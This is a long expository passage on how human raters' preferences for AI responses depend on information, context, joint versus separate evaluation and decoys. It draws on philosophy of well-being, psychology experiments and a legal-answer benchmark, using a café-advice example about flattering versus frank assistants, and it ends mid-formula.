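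Peter Railton saw a problem with asking what the informed person wants for herself, which is that her needs differ from those of the uninformed person. A rater who already knows everything about the café, for example, has no use for advice on it. Railton's solution, as Shemmer (2011) summarises it in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, is that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. The informed rater should therefore ask which response she would want the uninformed café owner to receive. She might find the arithmetic in C too obvious to interest her and still recommend C to the owner.

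In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls used the term "considered judgements" for moral judgements made in conditions where people tend to judge well. He excluded those they make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He then had them adjust their judgements and general principles until the two fit together. The rater might hold that an adviser should check figures, notice that her label for A conflicts with this, and revise one or the other. Rawls's conditions don't ensure that a rater knows the alternatives, since she may be calm, confident and impartial but never have seen C. Adjusting her judgements and principles gives her a reason to look for it, because she can't weigh her principles properly against options she hasn't considered.

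### How much information is enough

The philosopher David Enoch objects that people who ground a person's good in her desires have no reason to prefer informed desires to actual ones. He compares this to charging a watch's battery, which we do because the watch is supposed to track the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and charging the battery would be pointless. Sobel replies that information gives a person a more accurate idea of what she is choosing, so that she responds to the option as it really is. He compares this to finding out someone's favourite ice cream by having her cleanse her palate between flavours and taste them in varying order. These precautions are useful even though only her own liking can make a flavour her favourite.

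Sobel had earlier argued against full information in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), calling it "unworkable" as an account of how good a whole life is. The informed person would have to know what each life is like from the inside. *Against utilitarianism*, a discussion of the argument on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two ways she might find out. If she lives the lives in turn and remembers them, her memories change how she experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers a city, for example, experiences a village differently from someone who has known only the village. If she forgets each life before starting the next, her verdicts may conflict, and it is unclear how to combine them. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel as saying that the limitations the ideal removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value".

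*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) also questions whether a person's fully informed self has authority over her. Loeb (1995) explains in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* that these accounts appeal partly because they connect a person's good to her own motivations, which gives her a reason to care about it. Full information could break that connection. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her informed self needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, she may care no more about her informed self's wishes than someone who hates chocolate cares about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it. Rosati also doubts that the idea of a fully informed self is coherent. To fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, a person would have to change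 so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer either.

Most of the replies require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's objections don't apply if the adviser knows only what the person can know, and that Rosati herself speaks of someone free of distress and aware of the available information. Shemmer limits what an informed self could reasonably want for me by what it could reliably convey to me. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, counts a person's ideals among her motivations, so an informed self can take into account the kind of person she hopes to become. *Against utilitarianism* also reports a reply by Stephen Campbell, who accepts a ranking of lives that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

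Murphy drops the informed self and ties a person's good to her actual desires. This makes less difference for the café rater than one might expect, because she already wants sound advice and the sum in C just shows her that A doesn't provide it. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) keeps the informed versions and argues that they are more plausible than their critics maintain, but grants that they face serious conceptual and practical difficulties.

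The objections have little force when a rater compares A with B, because she can multiply 30 customers by £6 without experiencing two different lives. They have more force when she compares designs. A year with a blunt assistant might teach someone to value bluntness, while a year with a warm one might teach the same person to value warmth. Each later self would be well informed and would endorse the assistant she had. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the resulting difficulty: if preferences are to break the tie, something else has to determine which preference to use. Showing the rater more responses won't settle which one that should be.

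### Sour grapes and simple ignorance

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) describes adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they believe they can't have, without noticing the process. His example is the fable of the fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this process from learning through experience and from deliberately training oneself to want less. He argued that satisfied wants are a poor measure of how well someone is doing if a lack of options shaped those wants, since by that measure the fox loses nothing by going without grapes.

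Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who apparently felt no anger about their condition before a government programme reached their village. They did not think of themselves as malnourished, so their lack of anger came from ignorance as well as adaptation. Nussbaum concluded that we can't determine what people are owed from what they already want.

A rater who has only used flattering assistants and has never thought about a blunt one lacks information. She can't have talked herself out of wanting a blunt assistant, the way the fox talked itself out of wanting grapes it could see but not reach. A long-time user may be more like the fox. She may have asked chatbots for frank criticism many times, received praise, and decided that encouragement is all she wants from a machine.

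An experimenter could separate missing information from sour grapes by showing people response C, then telling half of them that the blunt assistant is available and the other half that the developer has withdrawn it. Someone who merely lacked information should think less of A in both groups. Someone with sour grapes should do so mainly when she believes she could have the blunt assistant. A third person might not change her mind in either group, because long use has changed her taste. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that appealing to informed preferences does not help when people adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, since their new preferences are no better informed than their old ones. A taste for flattery need not be addictive, but more facts would not remove it, so the developer would need another argument for or against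 serving it.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

So far, the rater has had a preference that more information might correct. The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found a reason to doubt that she always has one. They offered people pairs of bets such as this:

| | Safe bet | Long shot |
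|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 99% chance of $4 | 33% chance of $16 |
| Chance of losing | 1% chance of $1 | 67% chance of $2 |
| Expected value | $3.95 | $3.94 |

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and gave the lowest price they would accept for each. When they had chosen the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 83% of the time, although someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. 127 of the students did so every time they had chosen the safe bet. Reversals in the other direction were rare, so random error can't explain the pattern. Indifference can't easily explain it either, because the students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

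Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that the reversals occur because people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough for a long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The students' selling prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above expected value, while those for safe bets averaged 7 cents below. The researchers later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

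Real money and repetition did not remove the effect. In a third experiment, 14 men considered every choice and price three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and then played the bets. Eleven still reversed their preference at least once. The researchers interviewed them and urged them to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more changed only after hearing how someone could take their money by selling them the long shot at their own high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back for less. The other two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings.

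One participant, M. K., said that his valuation of the long shot "changed because it wasn't being compared with something." His remark fits the idea that missing alternatives matter, but the experiment can't confirm it because choosing and pricing involved different questions as well as different numbers of bets (two when choosing, one when pricing). The next section covers experiments that compare judging an option alone with judging it beside others.

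### No settled preference, or a bad measurement

One reading of the reversals is that people had no settled preference between the bets, but constructed one when asked, and that the question influenced which one they constructed. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this view to AI, arguing that people form preferences through their interactions with a system, so preferences measured at one moment can misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Lambert and colleagues point out that RLHF assumes preferences exist and can be measured, and that some behavioural economists doubt even that they exist.

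On the other reading, people have stable values and the questions distort their answers. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) had people rate how attractive gambles were and also price them. In some conditions, the same underlying values for chances and prizes could explain both sets of answers. People seemed to add the two values when rating and multiply them when pricing.

Some made-up numbers show how combining the same values differently can reverse a person's ranking of two bets. Ignoring the losses, suppose she values the safe bet's chance of winning at 0.99 and its $4 prize at 0.2, and the long shot's chance at 0.33 and its $16 prize at 0.7. Adding gives the safe bet 1.19 and the long shot 1.03. Multiplying gives them about 0.20 and 0.23, so the long shot now comes first. Her values are the same in both cases, so they don't reveal which order is her real preference unless there is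 also a reason to trust one way of combining them.

The two readings give a developer different work to do. If the rater has a preference and the form distorts it, the developer can ask in several ways, estimate the distortion and correct for it. Collecting more labels on the same form would only repeat the distortion. If she has no settled preference, there is nothing to recover, and the developer has to decide which facts and alternatives a fair question should put before her, and record them with the label. The form should also let her answer that she can't rank the responses, because a forced choice would produce a label that looks like any other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "preferential gaps" for cases where a person can't rank the options, such as a choice between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom.

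Both readings can be true of the same rater. She may have a firm preference for correct sums but none yet about how warm the answer should be. The interviews suggest that reflection can produce a more consistent answer, but they are weak evidence that it uncovers a preference people had all along. The interviewers pressed harder when someone refused to change, so some people may have revised their answers just to comply.

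### The case against aiming at preferences

If preferences depend this much on the question, perhaps developers should aim at something else. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a 2026 review of 94 papers, found that most did not define human values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this is backwards, because people prefer one answer to another for reasons, such as its honesty or helpfulness. A bare ranking omits those reasons, so it is a poor guide to what people would endorse in a new situation. The theory of maximising preferences also leaves open which preferences are acceptable, and whether an assistant should serve a person's current preferences or her future ones.

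Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that developers misdescribe preference labels. A rater who follows instructions to pick the more helpful or truthful response is judging each response by the standards for that kind of response, not reporting which one she wants for herself. The café rater might call B the better business advice but still prefer to receive A. If the form only asks which is "better", the developer can't tell which of these questions she answered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would train a general assistant to meet standards for a good assistant, and they think everyone affected should negotiate those standards. Labels would then be evidence of whether a response meets them.

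Informed preferences provide a partial reply. If people's wants change only because they learn, a developer can aim at what they would want after learning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss this reply themselves and accept it for learning and to some extent for reflection, but not for changes that come from drift, adaptation or a new way of life. They also accept that a learned reward can work for narrow tasks such as travel planning or maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another.

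A stronger reply is that standards also come from people's judgements. People who have only used flattering assistants might negotiate a flattering standard, so they need to see the alternatives as much as raters do. A written standard still has an advantage because people can dispute the reasons for it. For example, "Check the user's figures before praising the plan" applies to thousands of prompts, and someone can object to it without having seen response C. Preferences remain part of the evidence even if they aren't the final target.

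### When a changed label should count

These arguments support replacing a rater's first label with her second if she changed her mind because she better understood the responses or what an assistant could do, and if she accepts that as a reason. For example, the second label should count if she switched to B because C exposed the missing rent calculation. If she switched because C's tone made B seem friendly, it should count only if she decides on reflection that she wants to judge tone this way. If she learns about the rent and the blunt alternative and still prefers A, her label still reflects what she wants, although it doesn't make A good business advice. This standard requires only that she know the relevant facts and alternatives that she can take in, so it avoids most of the problems with requiring full information.

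Whether a set of labels meets this standard is a factual question. A developer cannot work out by argument how many of the raters who picked A would switch after reading C, how many of those would give the rent as their reason, or how many would switch back a week later.

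## Experiments outside AI on judging one option alone or beside others

Software designers often test an interface by asking people to rate a single prototype. Like a rater who sees one AI response, these people don't know what the alternatives could have been. Tohidi, Buxton and colleagues (2006), in *Getting the Right Design and the Design Right*, tested whether seeing the alternatives changes people's ratings.

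### Three paper thermostats

The researchers drew three control panels for a home heating system on index cards. They gave the panels the same functions and tried to make them equally good, but varied the style. The Circular design used dials and clock faces, the Tabular design drop-down lists, and the Linear design timelines with sliders. Forty-eight students and recent graduates of the University of Toronto tried the panels out by touching the cards while an assistant played the part of the computer.

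Thirty-six participants each used one of the three designs, 12 per design, and heard nothing about the other two. The remaining 12 used all three in turn and gave their ratings at the end. Everyone did the same four tasks, such as programming the heating for a holiday. They then answered eleven questions on a ten-point scale, about how easy each task was and about qualities such as readability. The researchers averaged the eleven answers into one score.

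| Design | Mean score when seen alone | Mean score in the group of three | Change | *p* value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 9.08 | 8.13 | −0.95 | 0.004 |
| Tabular | 8.83 | 8.39 | −0.44 | 0.064 |
| Linear | 7.92 | 6.89 | −1.03 | 0.014 |

The *p* value is the chance of a fall at least this large if the number of designs made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the falls for Circular and Linear are significant, and the fall for Tabular is just short of significant. The tests were one-tailed, meaning they tested only for a fall, not a rise. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the *p* values, but the falls for Circular and Linear would still be significant.

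Circular scored highest among people who saw one design, and Tabular scored highest among people who saw all three. Linear came last in both conditions. The winner led by only about a quarter of a point each time, and the researchers did not test whether the change in order could be due to chance. With 12 people per design, Circular's lead has a standard error of 0.22 points, so chance could easily account for it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people score a design higher when they see it alone, but not that seeing the alternatives changes which design they rate highest.

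Inflating every score by one point doesn't affect a reward model that learns from the gaps between scores, but it could turn a thumbs-down into a thumbs-up.

The researchers also analysed video recordings of 24 participants, six from each condition, and counted their statements about each design. The table gives the average number per person.

| Design | Praise: alone | Praise: in group | Criticism: alone | Criticism: in group | Substantial suggestions: alone | Substantial suggestions: in group |
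|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 6.42 | 2.67 | 1.83 | 2.50 | 2.17 | 1.67 |
| Tabular | 4.75 | 2.17 | 1.50 | 4.08 | 1.08 | 2.08 |
| Linear | 5.83 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 5.08 | 2.00 | 1.42 |

People who saw all three designs praised each one significantly less than people who saw it alone, but this may be partly because they had three designs to talk about. In total, they made about seven positive comments per person, slightly more than people who saw one design. The rise in criticism is harder to explain this way, because negative comments rose more than sixfold, from fewer than two per person to nearly 12, while the number of designs only tripled. When the designs were considered separately, however, only the rise for Linear was significant.

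Tohidi and colleagues found no significant change in substantial suggestions when people saw alternatives, although they had expected that seeing them would also give people more ideas for improvements. By analogy, a rater who has seen three responses may judge them more critically without being better at imagining a fourth.

None of the 36 people who saw one design rejected it outright, whereas 3 of the 12 who saw all three rejected one. The difference is smaller when counted by judgement, because each of those 12 people judged three designs. They made 3 rejections in 36 judgements, compared with none in 36. If the three rejections had fallen at random across the 72 judgements, there would be about a 12% chance that all of them came from the people who saw all three designs.

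Politeness could explain the whole pattern. Tohidi and colleagues suggest that showing several designs signals that the team has not committed to any of them, so people can criticise one without disappointing the experimenter. Dow, Glassco and colleagues (2010), in *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy*, also attribute the mild comments on single prototypes to a fear of offending the designer. But people may also have learned from the other designs what a heating control could be like. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because people who saw several designs had both less reason to be polite and more knowledge of the alternatives. An annotator who scores a chatbot's responses from home has little reason to be polite, so the result applies to AI labels mainly to the extent that learning explains it.

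Before the test, every participant looked at pictures of four heating controls already on the market, so even those who used only one design knew of some alternatives. The scores still differed between conditions, which suggests that seeing pictures of other products doesn't have the same effect as using them. The gap might have been wider without the pictures, but the experiment didn't test this because every group saw them.

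Tohidi and colleagues regard the ratings from people who saw all three designs as more considered, but they call this a working assumption. They had no known best design to check the ratings against, and they did not ask participants to rate the designs again later or say whether they stood by their scores.

### Qualities that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee proposed an explanation for such differences that does not involve politeness. He asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller dictionary offered more on average.

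In joint evaluation, the preference for the larger dictionary was highly significant (*p* < 0.001). In separate evaluation, the preference for the smaller one was only weakly supported (*p* = 0.1), but the change in preference between the two conditions was also highly significant.

According to Hsee, anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. A student who sees only one dictionary therefore has to rely on the cover, while a student who sees both notices that one has twice as many entries. Hsee calls the cover easy to evaluate independently and the number of entries hard to evaluate independently. The number of entries has more influence in joint evaluation than in separate evaluation.

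A small formula shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let *e* be the value of an option's easy quality, *h* the value of its hard quality, and κ the share of *h* that a person can judge without a comparison:

$$V_{\text{joint}} = e + h, \qquad V_{\text{separate}} = e + \kappa h$$

Suppose the extra entries are worth 10 points and the torn cover subtracts 4. In joint evaluation, the larger dictionary is 6 points better. If κ is 0.2, only 2 of the 10 points count in separate evaluation, and the larger dictionary is 2 points worse. Because κ discounts the entries but not the torn cover, the ranking reverses whenever κ is below 0.4. Xing's multiplier β, in the model of limited attention described earlier, shrinks the whole gap between two options, so it can make a choice nearly random but can't reverse it.

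Hsee tested the explanation by changing how easy a quality was to judge. He asked 202 students what they would pay for two CD changers, which are players that hold several discs. One held 5 discs and had a distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had a distortion of 0.01%. Every student knew that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that most models on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

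| What students knew and saw | 5 discs, better sound | 20 discs, worse sound |
|---|---|---|
| No range, both players | $228 | $204 |
| No range, one player | $212 | $256 |
| Range, both players | $222 | $186 |
| Range, one player | $222 | $177 |

Students who were not told the range of distortion among players on the market offered more for the player that held more discs when they saw only one player (separate evaluation), but less for it when they saw both (joint evaluation). Students who were told the range offered less for it in both cases. Those who saw it alone offered $177, compared with $256 from students who weren't told the range, because they could tell that its distortion was close to the worst on the market.

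A new fact changed these students' judgement even though they saw no second player. Part of what a rater lacks when she sees only one response may therefore be knowledge of how good or bad responses can be, which she might learn without seeing every alternative.

A later experiment by Hsee and colleagues shows how strongly such knowledge affects scores. They asked 294 students to rate, from 0 to 10, a foreign applicant's potential to succeed in college, based on her result in an unfamiliar exam. Each student saw one of four possible results.

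| What students knew about the exam | Result of 1,100 | Result of 1,200 | Result of 1,300 | Result of 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that higher is better | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The worst is 1,100 and the best 1,400 | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Ratings rose by 0.7 points from the lowest result to the highest when students knew nothing about the exam, and by 5.3 points when they knew its range. Raters who don't know how specific business advice can be might similarly give vague and specific advice almost the same score. Raters who have only used flattering assistants have the wrong range in mind, so the best flattering response may seem close to the best possible response.

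More information can also create a mismatch between separate and joint evaluation. Hsee had 98 students price two televisions, one rated 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, the other rated 40 and 18. When the numbers had no stated meaning, the clearer television did better whether students saw one television or both. When Hsee revealed that the warranty numbers were months, students who saw both televisions still offered more for the clearer one, but students who saw only one tended to offer more for the one with the longer warranty. This preference was not significant by itself (*p* = 0.12), but the difference between separate and joint evaluation was. A developer who explains to raters how to spot a formatting mistake, but not how to spot bad business advice, could skew their scores in a similar way.

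In all these cases, each product was better in one respect, so a person could reasonably prefer either. Hsee and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one option was plainly better. One vendor put 8 ounces of ice cream in a 10-ounce cup, and another put 7 ounces in a 5-ounce cup. People who saw both servings correctly valued the 8 ounces more highly. But people who saw only the overfilled small cup valued it more highly than others valued the 8 ounces when they saw only that. Hsee (1998) calls this the less-is-better effect and found it only in separate evaluation.

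Separate evaluation also helps to explain the reversals that Lichtenstein and Slovic found between choosing bets in pairs and pricing them one at a time. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, participants favoured riskier gambles when they judged them separately and safer ones when they judged them together, whether they were choosing or pricing. This supports the explanation given by M. K., the participant who had blamed the missing comparison for his change of mind.

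### Alternatives that people know about but do not consider

People may know about an alternative even when they aren't shown it. For example, shoppers know that they could spend their money on something else. The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of the best alternative given up, and economists' theories assume that people take it into account. *Opportunity Cost Neglect* (Frederick, Novemsky and colleagues, 2009) argues that shoppers often don't, because they would have to think of the alternatives themselves.

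The researchers reminded some people of other uses for their money. These people bought less often, and when they chose between products, more of them chose the cheaper one. The reminders had these effects even under conditions that encouraged people to think hard. If shoppers had already been weighing other uses for the money, a reminder should have made little difference. Some people may have taken it as a hint not to buy, but the shift towards cheaper products fits the idea that they had started thinking about what else they could buy.

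The effect varied with people's general attitudes to spending, but in five experiments by Plantinga (2015), reminders influenced poor and rich participants equally. Poor people might be expected to need no reminder, because they have to give up more for each purchase. Evidently, having strong practical reasons to think about alternatives doesn't ensure that people do so.

Unlike the students in the CD experiment, who lacked a fact about the market, people here had the relevant fact and failed to use it. The café rater may likewise know that an assistant can be blunt but not think of this when she reads A. If so, asking raters whether they know about blunt assistants would not reveal what they had in mind while labeling.

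The analogy is imperfect because a shopper who buys one thing has less money for another, while a user can give a thumbs-up to every response. The user therefore has even less reason than the shopper to think about what she is giving up, but *Opportunity Cost Neglect* is about purchases and doesn't test this.

### When comparison exaggerates a difference

Although joint evaluation looks like the better method so far, comparing options side by side makes people overestimate how much a small difference will affect their experience of the option they end up with. Hsee and Jiao Zhang described this problem in 2004 and called it distinction bias. It matters because people usually live with one option at a time. For example, a shopper may pay extra for the slightly brighter of two televisions, although she would have enjoyed either just as much at home, with no second screen beside it.

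The same mismatch exists in AI training, where a rater compares two responses but a user normally reads one. If the two café responses differ only in whether they use bullet points, the rater may choose the one with bullet points every time, even though the café owner might never have noticed the formatting.

Fitting a reward model can make this worse. If 95% of raters prefer the tidier of two layouts, it scores about 3 points higher, even if all of them consider the difference trivial. If most raters miss a ruinous error in one response and only 55% choose the correct one, the correct response scores just 0.2 points higher. The score gap reflects how consistently raters chose, which need not match how much the difference matters to a user.

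Distinction bias is a reason to discount differences that matter only through how a response feels to read. Other differences have consequences whether or not the user notices them. The café owner may not notice that A's takings figure is wrong, but she will still run out of money. Comparing responses is an advantage when it draws attention to such a difference, so developers shouldn't switch to separate evaluation merely because users see a single response.

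Sunstein (2018) argues in *On preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* that neither separate nor joint evaluation is reliable in general. In separate evaluation, people disregard or play down important qualities they can't assess, while in joint evaluation they may give too much weight to qualities that hardly affect their experience. Which is better therefore depends on what the judgement is for.

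Hsee and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White about a dispute between neighbours. One settlement gave the participant $600 and the neighbour $800, while the other gave each of them $500. When people compared the two, 75% found the unequal settlement more acceptable, but when they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal one higher.

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to evaluability: people can recognise an unequal split without a comparison but may not know whether $600 is a good result. The participant learns from the comparison that insisting on equality costs her $100. She may be glad to know this, or she may feel that the extra money distracted her from what was fair. Both answers are sincere and she understands the sums, so an experimenter would have to ask her which one she endorses.

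Whoever chooses the mode can also influence which option is preferred. Hsee advises manufacturers to invite comparison if their product is better in ways that are hard to judge alone, and to avoid it if their advantages are easy to see. Similarly, for an AI developer, scoring single responses would favour an assistant whose warmth is obvious, while comparing responses would give more weight to qualities such as specificity, provided the responses differ in them.

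### How an added option can distort a choice

Research on context effects suggests that adding more alternatives does not always improve judgements, even though one alternative improves some of them. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (Liu and He, 2024) gives the example of a shop that sells a basic smartphone for $300 and a premium one for $600. The shop then adds a mid-range phone for $599. Hardly anyone wants the mid-range phone, since the premium one costs only a dollar more, but adding it can make the premium phone look like a bargain.

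Suppose that shoppers split evenly between the first two phones, and that after the change 40% choose the basic phone, 58% the premium one and 2% the mid-range one. The premium phone has gained 8 percentage points because a worse product has joined it. This is the attraction effect, and the mid-range phone is a decoy. The result breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which would have kept the first two phones level at 49% each. It also breaks a weaker rule called regularity, according to which adding an option can never make an existing one more popular:

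$$P(\text{premium} \mid \text{three phones}) \le P(\text{premium} \mid \text{two phones})$$

To favor one option, the target, a decoy has to be clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the other option, the competitor. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2025), in *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, explain why with a simple model in which people compare options in pairs and count the wins. If the target and competitor tie, and only the target beats the decoy, the target has one win and the competitor has none. If both beat the decoy, they have one win each and remain tied.

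In the café example, response D could be a decoy for A. D is as warm as A but vaguer, so it is clearly worse. D is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than B, the impersonal checklist, because it is warmer but contains less. Adding D could therefore push a rater towards A without giving her any new information about A or B.

The compromise effect is a related pattern in which an option becomes more popular when it is in the middle of a range. A rater might choose A, which flatters, over B, which gives no opinion. If she also sees C, which bluntly tells the owner not to sign the lease, B lies between two extremes and may seem the safest choice. She might also switch to B because of what she learned about the rent from C. An experimenter can't distinguish these two causes by counting switches from A to B, but could test a version of C that is equally blunt and leaves out the information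 about the rent.

Adding options can also change the gap between separate and joint evaluation. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) added a third option to pairs known to produce reversals, and the reversals changed in two of its studies. The result of joint evaluation can therefore depend on which options a person compares.

#### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

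Huber, Payne and Puto first demonstrated the attraction effect in 1982. Other researchers have since reported it in consumer choices, gambles and judgements of size, and in honeybees and slime moulds. But in 2014, two papers, one by Frederick, Lee and Baskin and the other by Yang and Lynn, reported results in which the effect was inconsistent, weak or reversed.

Huber and colleagues replied that the attraction effect should appear only under certain conditions, which Rath and colleagues list. People must not strongly prefer one of the main options or have strong feelings about the decoy. They must also recognize that the decoy is worse than the target, and differences in how individuals weigh the options' qualities can obscure the effect. Trendl and colleagues (2021) then used films in a test that met all these conditions and found an effect of precisely zero. They concluded that the effect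 may be limited to the simplified options that experimenters tend to use.

Rath and colleagues defend the attraction effect by adding another condition, which they illustrate with rectangles. The target is 10 units wide and 5 high, and the competitor is 5 wide and 10 high, so each has an area of 50. The decoy is 10 wide and 4 high, which makes it no better than the target in either dimension but wider than the competitor. Only the target beats the decoy when people compare widths and heights separately. If they judge area instead, both options beat the decoy, whose area is 40, and the model predicts no attraction effect.

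In four experiments, they found a clear effect with star shapes for which people reliably saw the decoy as worse than the target but not as clearly worse than the competitor. They found no average effect with rectangles in a triangular layout, where earlier researchers had reported a reversed effect. An experimenter can check their condition on the decoy beforehand by having people compare the options in pairs. But their shapes are very different from films, so the experiments don't explain the result of Trendl and colleagues unless the film decoys also failed the condition.

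AI responses resemble films more than rectangles, since they have many qualities and people differ in how they value them. This suggests that decoys will usually have little effect on raters. Responses from the same model may be an exception because they are often near-copies. If one is an obviously worse version of another, it could act as a decoy that makes the better one more appealing. A simple pairwise comparison avoids this risk because it includes only two responses, but the risk arises when raters choose from or rank a larger set.

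#### Decoys in health information

Liu and He's experiment is closer to AI labelling because participants had to read and judge texts. They were given questions about COVID-19 treatments, such as whether hydroxychloroquine works, and pages of search results. One result, the target, contained misinformation that looked credible. In the treatment groups, the researchers added a decoy containing more obvious misinformation on a similar subtopic. Participants opened at least three articles on each of four result pages and rated the credibility of each article from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed data from 540 people.

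Across all sessions, the decoy did not make the target seem more credible. The target's average rating went from 3.95 to 3.98 on blood-pressure drugs and COVID-19, from 3.68 to 3.62 on hydroxychloroquine, and from 3.96 to 4.01 on monoclonal antibodies. None of these changes was significant.

Liu and He then found scattered effects in smaller groups. On blood-pressure drugs, people who opened the decoy before the target rated the target 4.44, compared with 3.95 in the control group. On hydroxychloroquine, the decoy raised the target's rating from 3.43 to 3.97 among people who had said beforehand that they knew the answer. Among people who were unsure, it lowered the rating from 3.97 to 3.40.

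The experiment is weak evidence that decoys systematically distort people's judgements of text. Of the 12 comparisons in smaller groups, three showed a significant effect in the expected direction and one showed the reverse. Participants also chose which articles to open, so those who clicked on the decoy may have differed from the control group in other ways. Still, the opposite shifts on hydroxychloroquine raise the possibility that a decoy could mislead some raters and alert others to the same misinformation, and averaging their ratings would hide this.

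Liu and He also gave the task to nine language models, and some were more susceptible than people. GPT-4o rated the misinformation as significantly more credible beside a decoy on all three topics when it could see its earlier ratings, but on only one when it judged each result page without them. Developers who use a model to judge responses therefore can't assume it will avoid context effects, although the models tested were from 2024.

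### From products to AI responses

The CD changers had two important qualities, each stated as a number. A rater of business advice first has to find the qualities in several paragraphs of text. Sound advice is therefore probably even harder to recognise alone than low distortion, but seeing a second response may also help less, because it takes skill to tell which of two cash-flow forecasts is realistic, while anyone can see that 20,000 entries is more than 10,000. Response C helps the café rater because it includes the arithmetic. If it had confidently given another wrong figure instead, she would have learned only that at least one of the responses was mistaken.

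Annotators also differ from the students in these experiments because they may read hundreds of responses, while the students judged only a few unfamiliar products. Hsee and colleagues describe separate and joint evaluation as the two ends of a continuum, because someone who judges options one at a time can still remember earlier ones. Dow and colleagues had each of their online raters assess at least 50 advertisements, partly because seeing many helped them calibrate their judgements. Experienced annotators should therefore suffer less from the problems of separate evaluation than Hsee's students did, but they can only remember what they have seen. If all the responses came from flattering assistants, an annotator would have a good sense of how specific advice can be but little sense of how frank it can be.

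The thermostat experiment comes closest to the problem of missing designs, because participants used each design instead of reading one sample of it. Four tasks were enough for them to get to know a thermostat, but three responses to the café prompt would not be enough to recognise a flattering assistant. An equivalent experiment with assistants would have people bring several plans of varying quality to each assistant before rating any of the assistants.

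## Experiments comparing scores, rubrics and pairwise choices on AI responses

Experiments that compare ways of collecting human judgments usually ask people about individual AI responses rather than whole assistants. To find out whether scores or choices give better labels, an experimenter needs a standard independent of both, such as a set of responses whose quality order was fixed in advance.

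*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) built such an order into answers to 30 legal tasks. One task was to find the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control of the company would trigger. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, which the researchers called excellent, good and intermediate. The instructions to the model differed only in the level it should aim for on six qualities: depth of analysis, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, nuance and willingness to take a position.

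### Lawyers judging legal work

Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, they received one answer from each of the three levels, without being told which was which. On some tasks, they scored all three answers against a rubric that legal experts had written for that task. It gave points for what an answer should contain and deducted points for faults such as invented facts. On other tasks, they compared the answers in pairs and had to pick a winner each time, because the form didn't allow ties. The formats alternated, so no lawyer used both on the same task. In total, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise choices.

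| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| How often one lawyer put the higher-level answer first | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per score or choice | 4.73 minutes | 1.92 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the lawyers' combined order matched the intended one, and random orders would average 0. The win rate in the second row compares two answers judged by the same lawyer and counts equal rubric scores as half a win.

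Pairwise choices did better on both measures, but the advantage looks enormous on one and modest on the other. The reason is that the rank correlation pools many lawyers before checking the order. About 17 lawyers judged each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently picks the higher level with probability *p*, the chance that most of them do is

$$P(\text{majority correct}) = \sum_{k=9}^{17} \binom{17}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{17-k}$$

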